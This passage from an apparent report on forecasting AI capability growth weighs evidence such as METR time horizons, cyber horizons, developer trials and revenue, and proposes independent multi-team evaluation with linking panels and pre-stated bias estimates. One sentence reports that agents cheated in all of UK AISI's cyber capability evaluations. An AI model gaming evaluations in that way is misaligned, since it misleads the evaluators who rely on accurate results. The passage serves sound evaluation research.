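It is hard to say which way Anthropic's interests would push the estimate. Fast progress appeals to investors, but a doubling of its pace due to AI would meet a threshold in the company's own safety policy. In August, Anthropic published a document saying that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version of the document gave a central estimate just below 2, and that the company thought this was more likely too high than too low but considered a factor above 2 plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says the models of mid-July may already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

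Mowshowitz observes that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration, which makes wishful interpretation less likely. The apparent acceleration could still come from an error in the benchmarks, which METR says are increasingly saturated, or from an unusually slow historical rate that makes normal progress look fast.

### Agreement on checkable tasks

Nearly all the evidence on well-specified tasks points to fast progress, and much of it to acceleration. METR's time horizons, the ECI and Anthropic's internal scores all began rising faster, and TasteVal found rapid gains on a skill that none of them measures directly. Revenue, which doesn't depend on test tasks, supports the same conclusion. If progress had been slow, it would take several unrelated errors to produce this pattern.

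The measures agree less about acceleration. Anthropic's index and TasteVal also depend on tasks with measurable results, so they don't resolve Epoch AI's worry that the speed-up might be confined to programming and mathematics. Revenue is the main measure that doesn't depend on such tasks, but its acceleration partly depends on which company was growing.

Outside such tasks, the evidence on how much AI can do is conflicting. Models choose experiments better than experts do, but they have not designed an evaluation that METR's staff would use. Estimates of how much AI speeds up technical work range from 1.04 to 12 times. They differ partly because they cover different dates and different people, and the trials and surveys also have biases in opposite directions. In METR's first trial, the developers' own estimates differed from the measured times even though both covered the same people doing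 the same work.

METR produced half of the ten kinds of evidence in the table. Its developer trial and code reviews were much less favourable to AI than its graph, so the results don't all agree just because they come from one organisation. But much of what the public sees depends on one group's interests and budget. Most of METR's other studies also cover only one or two dates, so they can test what a long horizon means in practice but can't yet replace the graph's doubling time.

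| Evidence | Who measured it, and how | Main result | Most likely bias | Shared with METR's series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizons in other fields | METR, from existing benchmarks, 2025 | Similar for maths; 40–100 times shorter for visual computer use | Rough human times; either direction | Organisation, method, mostly checkable tasks |
| Cyber horizons | UK AI Security Institute, cyber tasks, 2025 | Doubling about every 8 months | Artificial tasks; too high for real attacks | Idea of a horizon, checkable tasks |
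| Company horizons | OpenAI and Google, internal work; comparison by Naam | METR-based extrapolations 33 and 41 times longer | Uncertain conversion and choice of tasks; either direction | Idea of a horizon; extrapolations use METR's scale |
| Judgment tasks | Kinniment and colleagues, scored by METR staff | No AI-designed evaluation judged useful | High pass mark; too low | Organisation |
| Code review | METR, with project maintainers | Roughly half of test-passing solutions rejected | No chance to revise; too low | Organisation, software tasks |
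| Developer trials | METR, randomised by task | 19% slowdown in 2025; 1.04–1.2 times speed-up in 2026 | Developers withheld suitable tasks; too low | Organisation, software work |
| Staff surveys | Anthropic, employees' own estimates | About 4 times, later about 12 | Overestimated speed and low-value work; too high | Mostly software work |
| Revenue | AI companies' sales, compiled by Todd | Annual growth of 3.2, 4.7, then 8 times | Changing mix of companies; acceleration too high | Coding is a major product |
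| TasteVal | Jaffe and Sherburn, 8 research tasks, 24 experts | 2.3 times the best human efficiency | Quick feedback from experiments; too high for open-ended research | Tasks with measurable results |
| Progress at Anthropic | METR, internal data and interviews | About 2 times the old pace (1.3–3) | Benchmark tuning and a slow baseline, too high; saturation, too low | Organisation, checkable tasks |

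## A design for independent evidence on capability trends

Nobody planned the existing studies of AI progress as a set. They cover different work, people and dates, so their disagreements are hard to interpret. Researchers planning a set of studies would first decide what question to answer, then choose methods whose errors have different causes.

Parts of this programme come from published proposals, but the combination is untested. Costa lists nine requirements, including a panel of open-weight models that researchers test repeatedly, replication by several laboratories, and experiments in real workplaces. Sarma and colleagues recommend permanent evaluation teams outside the AI companies, test questions that developers can't see, and monitoring much more often than once a year. The other parts apply psychology's multi-site studies and epidemiology's triangulation to AI. They are the two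 layers, the separate groups of human experts, the advance statements of bias, and the rules for reading the results.

### One question, separate teams

The teams need a shared question precise enough to answer with every method. One candidate is the number of doublings per year in the length of software job that AI systems complete to a client's standard, with length measured as the working time an experienced professional would need. The teams also have to agree on the period, the success rate and the computing budget.

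Two careful teams could report different growth rates for the same models if they set different budgets for tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without the limit, the newest models succeed so often that the institute can't calculate a horizon. Recent models also gain the most from a larger budget, so a fixed limit makes progress look slower than it is.

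Each team would write its own tasks, time its own experts, choose its own scoring method and have its own funder. With separate tasks and experts, a flaw in one team's tasks or human completion times would not affect the others. If some teams scored work automatically and others asked clients to judge it, comparing their results would reveal any gap between test scores and usefulness. Separate funding would prevent one organisation's budget cut, or its stake in the results, from affecting every series.

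Before seeing any results, each team would publish its analysis plan and a statement of its method's likely bias. The statement should give the direction, rough size and cause of the bias in the estimated growth rate, not in the capability level. For example, a team with a fixed token limit would say that its method is likely to make growth look too slow, while a team whose tasks resemble the ones developers train on would say that growth is likely to look too fast.

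### Several teams running one suite

In the first layer, several teams run the same suite on the same models, which shows how much a result depends on who does the testing. *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Singapore AISI, 2024) describes a small trial of this in 2024, in which government institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model, on school maths problems. Singapore got 89.9%, Britain 94.8% and the United States 96.4%. The institutes then compared their code and found that they had extracted answers differently and allowed different output lengths. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

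The three teams disagreed more on a reading test, for which they deliberately wrote different prompts. Britain scored 73.3, Singapore 77.5 and the United States, which had put extra work into its instructions, 82.7. If those scores were success rates, the gap between the highest and lowest would be about 0.55 in log-odds. On METR's suite, with a steepness of 0.6, that gap would move a horizon by 0.9 doublings. That shift wouldn't affect the growth rate if each team kept the same set-up for years, but programmes do replace their software, as METR did in 2026.

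Testing agents probably leaves more room for such differences. BABL AI's *Korea and Singapore Test AI Agents for Data Leakage* describes a test in which the two countries saw similar patterns but Korea's scores were lower. Both countries attributed the gap to differences in scaffolding and environment. Cheating could also cause such differences, because a team that reads its agents' logs closely will disallow successes that another team counts. UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work*, an index of the institute's publications, reports cheating in all of the institute's cyber capability evaluations.

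A joint testing exercise can have many participants but few independent runs. Bodies from nine governments took part in the one described in *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026). Singapore ran the main experiment for the tests of fraud and data leakage, and the others mostly translated tasks and judged the results, although France and Korea also ran variations. Three members ran the cybersecurity tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Such exercises are meant to improve methods and are good for that, but they aren't designed to estimate the variance between teams.

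About five teams should each run the suite without comparing notes and publish their results before they fix one another's mistakes. The spread of these first results estimates the between-site variance of the random-effects model, including variance from ordinary bugs. The spread of the corrected results shows how much variance remains after people have checked the work. A forecaster using a new, unchecked series should assume the first, larger spread. METR's series has had years of scrutiny, so the smaller spread probably fits it better.

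### Different methods

The second layer uses different methods to expose faults that every run of one suite would share. It draws on other suites with their own human completion times, reviews of finished projects by the people who would use them, randomised trials, and company records of the work that AI agents do.

UK AISI already runs something close to a second suite. It has its own cybersecurity tasks, and it timed its own experts on over a third of them. In February 2026, it estimated that the 80% time horizon on these tasks had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, down from its November 2025 estimate of eight months. Leaving out any one model gives a doubling time of 4.1 to 5 months. UK AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months for METR's software tasks over a similar period.

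A third team, Lyptus Research, has used METR's method with ten security professionals. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the team found a doubling time of 5.7 months since 2024 and 9.8 months since 2019. If the three recent rates described the same work, the time horizon would take 31 months to grow from 12 hours to 2,000 hours at METR's rate, 35 at UK AISI's and 42 at Lyptus's.

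The rough agreement is good evidence that the rapid growth METR measured doesn't come from its particular tasks or contractors. It does little to address the worry that developers train on checkable problems, because success at hacking a test system is checkable too. The differences between the teams' results are also hard to interpret, because the teams used different success rates, token limits and starting dates.

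New suites should come with the two diagnostic plots that Nguyen and Fithian propose. One plots each task's difficulty for AI against the time it takes people, and the other plots each system's success rate against task length. The plots would show whether a new suite has a flat stretch like the one they found between 2 and 30 minutes in METR's suite.

Methods that don't rely on test tasks are less developed. NIST, the US standards agency, is accepting comments until 22 February 2027 on the draft practices for uplift studies in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) ("SI" is short for super intelligence, the agency's current term). Common practices would make trials by different groups easier to compare, but could give every trial the same flaw.

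### The linking panel

Suites wear out. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already described the expanded suite as nearly saturated. UK AISI has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Claude Mythos Preview solved all of them every time. A programme that lasts for years will have to replace its suites, and each replacement needs a link to the old scale:

$$\log_2 H_{\text{new}} = a + \beta \log_2 H_{\text{old}}$$

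Any $\beta$ other than 1 changes the doubling time, as happened between the two versions of METR's suite. Costa fitted this line to seven systems that METR had measured on both versions and estimated $\beta$ at 1.21, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. That is close to the 1.26 calculated from the pairs METR announced, but the interval is so wide that a doubling time of five months on the old suite could correspond to anything from 3.6 to 4.9 months on the new one.

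More common systems would narrow it. If $s$ is the scatter around the line and $\sigma_x$ is the spread of the old log-horizons, the standard error of the slope is roughly

$$\frac{s}{\sigma_x\sqrt{n}}$$

Costa calculates that with seven systems, an analyst has an 80% chance of detecting a slope that differs from 1 by about 25%. Detecting a 10% difference with the same reliability would take about 31. A similar calculation for MMLU and MMLU-Pro, two tests of academic knowledge, gives 23 systems. A 10% error in slope changes a forecast wait of 30 months by about three months, so a panel of 23 to 31 systems would be large enough for most forecasts.

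Costa treats these numbers as illustrations because they depend on the scatter and spread staying the same. By the same formula, a panel whose horizons were spread twice as widely would need about ten systems instead of 31. A panel should therefore include some very weak models, although they are of no interest in themselves.

Anyone can rerun exactly the same open-weight model years later, while closed models can change or disappear. For example, UK AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview that had the same name as the earlier version but completed a simulated attack no model had finished before. Evaluators can also run open models on their own machines, so the developer never sees the private tasks.

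If the panel's scores on an unchanged suite rise after a software update, the update is the likely cause, since the models are the same. The panel can also help detect leaked tasks. A leak can help only models trained after it, so new models would improve by a suspicious amount on the leaked tasks while the panel's scores stayed the same. Each new version of a suite should therefore keep some old tasks as well as old models.

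Much of the data still has to be collected, since none of the 35 open-weight systems in Costa's audit had a METR horizon. UK AISI found that the best open models matched closed models from four to seven months earlier on cyber tasks. At a four-month doubling time, that lag puts the frontier one or two doublings beyond the panel's range. A 10% error in the link's slope, extended over two doublings, adds an error of only 0.2 of a doubling. The error would be larger if the link bends near the top, so evaluators should also run a few frontier models on both suites while those models are available.

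Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* that the usual statistical tools for putting tests on one scale come from human testing. AI benchmarks have fewer test-takers and far more questions than human tests, and the test-takers' abilities often fall into clusters. The choice of scale can also change the result. In Costa's comparison of MMLU and MMLU-Pro, the slope is 0.98 in log-odds but 1.31 in percentages.

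### What a dated forecast should report

Costa also proposes a minimum standard for any forecast that gives a date. It has six items:

1. The target, the population it covers and the exact quantity the forecaster is estimating.
2. The benchmark and its version, any changes to its tasks, and the link between versions.
3. The model tested, with its scaffold, tools, scoring method and computing budget.
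4. The systems for which both sides of the extrapolated relationship are known, such as compute and capability, and how the forecaster treats missing data.
5. The sources of the evidence, how far they depend on one another, and any independent replications.
6. A test of the method on past data, with its rules fixed in advance, that also covers periods when the benchmark changed.

For the earlier calculation, which extrapolates from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 to 2,000 hours by the summer of 2028, METR's publications cover most of items 2 and 3. The forecaster would still have to say whether 2,000 hours means a score on METR's suite or the ability to do a year of someone's job, state that one programme supplied both the starting point and the growth rate, and show how well the method would have predicted earlier horizons. This information would not make the date right, but it would help a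 critic see what to check.

A forecaster should also state the expected bias of each source and give the date they would forecast without that source.

### What existing programmes supply

Four organisations already do much of this work:

| Programme | What it supplies | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Horizons back to 2019, human times, public code and data | Limited capacity; few human times for long tasks |
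| Epoch AI | An index that links dozens of benchmarks, with public code | Many scores come from outsiders with different set-ups |
| UK AISI | Cyber horizons from its own tasks and experts | Only six tasks of eight hours or more |
| CAISI | Open and closed models on one scale, with private tests and fixed budgets | No conversion to human time |

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, used 16 benchmarks and 35 models to compare DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, with American ones (CAISI, 2026). It chose the benchmarks in advance and controlled scaffolds and token budgets. CAISI used slightly more models than Costa estimates for a linking panel, so a panel of that size is feasible, although CAISI's method doesn't require running every model on every test.

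The main thing missing is overlap between the sets of models that different evaluations cover. Ho and colleagues found that 20 of the 38 benchmarks in their index shared fewer than five models with METR's data, too few for a useful comparison. The easiest improvement would be for METR, UK AISI and CAISI to run about thirty of the same models on one another's suites. UK AISI and CAISI most recently worked together on the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), but they published a joint result. Separate results would have shown how much the two teams' measurements differ.

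An evaluator that is independent of AI companies can still have other interests. CAISI, now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), lists among its tasks helping to ensure "U.S. dominance of international SI standards". That is a reason to also get a comparison of American and Chinese models from another organization. This interest matters less when measuring only how fast American models improve.

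### A worked example

Suppose three methods address the shared question about software jobs that meet a client's standard. The numbers here are invented. Several teams run test suites, which they expect to overstate growth by 0.5 doublings a year because developers train their models on similar tasks. Another group asks clients to review finished projects and expects no bias. The last group uses company records of jobs that agents completed and clients accepted. It expects these records to understate growth by the same amount, because companies take longer to trust AI with longer jobs.

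Each estimate has a standard error of 0.5 doublings a year, which includes uncertainty about its bias. The errors of the suites and the reviews have a correlation of 0.5, since researchers choose self-contained jobs for both. The errors of the company records are unrelated to either. By the effective-number formula, the suites and reviews together count as 1.33 sources, and the records bring the total to 2.33. With $g$ for each method's growth in doublings a year, the best combined estimate is

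$$\hat g = \tfrac{2}{7}(g_{\text{suites}} - 0.5) + \tfrac{2}{7}\,g_{\text{reviews}} + \tfrac{3}{7}(g_{\text{records}} + 0.5)$$

and its standard error is 0.33. The event is six doublings away. Three possible sets of results, as doubling times in months, look like this:

| Results | Suites | Reviews | Records | Combined | Wait in months (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3.9 | 23 (19–30) |
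| Split as predicted | 4 | 5 | 6 | 4.9 | 29 (23–39) |
| Split in reverse | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.6 | 28 (22–36) |

If the methods agree, the forecaster should move the date earlier and be more confident in it. The suites alone, corrected for their expected bias, would have given a wait of 29 months, with a range of 21 to 47. Agreement suggests the suites exaggerated less than their makers feared. This agreement is convincing because the methods' expected biases point in opposite directions.

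If the results split as predicted, nothing is wrong. The suites give four months and the records six, and the correction brings all three estimates close to five. The forecaster should use the combined figure, which puts the event five months later than the suites' uncorrected rate does, and should not go back to four months just because the suites are the best-known source.

The reverse split gives nearly the same combined figure, but the forecaster shouldn't use that figure. According to a chi-squared test, a disagreement this large would occur only about one time in 80 if the error estimates that the teams stated in advance were right, so at least one of those estimates is probably wrong. With the stated corrections, the suites alone imply a wait of 48 months and the records alone imply 21. The forecaster should give that whole range until someone finds the cause of the disagreement.

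The teams could first add longer tasks to check whether the suites are close to saturation, which would flatten their trend. Companies may also be working through a backlog of jobs that AI could already do a year ago, which would make the records grow faster than capability. The researchers could test this by looking only at companies that adopted agents early. They must not rewrite the bias statements to fit the results and then publish the 28-month figure.

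### Cost, delay and other objections

The design would be expensive, mainly because people have to be paid to attempt the tasks. METR's 2025 paper used 2,529 hours of human attempts, which would cost about $380,000 at an assumed $150 an hour. At that rate, four attempts at one month-long task would take 668 hours and cost $100,000. Thirty such tasks would cost $3 million, and few funders would pay that five times.

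A second team can learn a lot without timing every task. It could pick 30 of METR's tasks, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from one minute to 17 hours, and have one new person complete each. That would take about 74 hours, plus the time lost on failed attempts. Based on the scatter Barry measured in METR's data, the comparison would measure any overall error in METR's times to within half a doubling. It would probably also detect an error that changed the slope by a quarter. There is no cheap substitute for timing people on the longest tasks, where a check matters most. Computing costs are easier to control, and UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the estimate is precise enough.

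Delay is a harder problem. If the horizon doubles every four months, the systems tested in a nine-month trial are more than two doublings behind by the time the results come out. Such a trial is still useful for calibration, because the ratio between test results and performance in real work probably changes more slowly than either of them. Forecasters can use fast measures every month and correct them when results from slower ones arrive. In simulations by Ho and colleagues, an index built from many benchmarks usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, though with many false alarms.

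Lifland and colleagues now expect AI to automate research during 2027 unless there is a deliberate slowdown. If they are right, a trial that starts in early 2027 may produce results too late to matter. Anyone who takes that forecast seriously should fund overlapping tests and company records before funding a trial.

Adding a bad measure to a good one can also make the combined estimate less accurate. Suppose METR's growth rate has a standard error of 0.3 doublings a year and an independent measure has one of 0.9. A plain average of the two has an error of 0.47, which is worse than using METR's measure alone. Weighting by precision gives 0.28, which is slightly better. The objection is therefore right about plain averages. It is also right about weights that depend on arbitrary choices, such as how a benchmark is divided. Ho and colleagues note that splitting one benchmark into two similar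 halves would double its weight in their index. The weights should come from the errors each team stated in advance, and a measure with an unknown bias should get very little weight.

Finally, developers may optimise for every public test, in which case using ten would be no safer than using one. CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro suggests how large the problem could be. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to report, the model looked about as capable as American models released two months earlier. On CAISI's suite, which includes private tests, it matched one released eight months earlier. DeepSeek may have trained for the public tests, or it may have reported only those on which the model did well. Either way, if CAISI's suite is the better guide, a forecaster who relied on DeepSeek's selection would have overestimated the model's progress by six months.

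More public benchmarks won't solve this, but private ones help. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. Sarma and colleagues also suggest tests with new questions every month. Even then, developers can train models on the same type of problem. Accepted work is a safer measure, because training a model until clients accept more of its work improves the capability being forecast.
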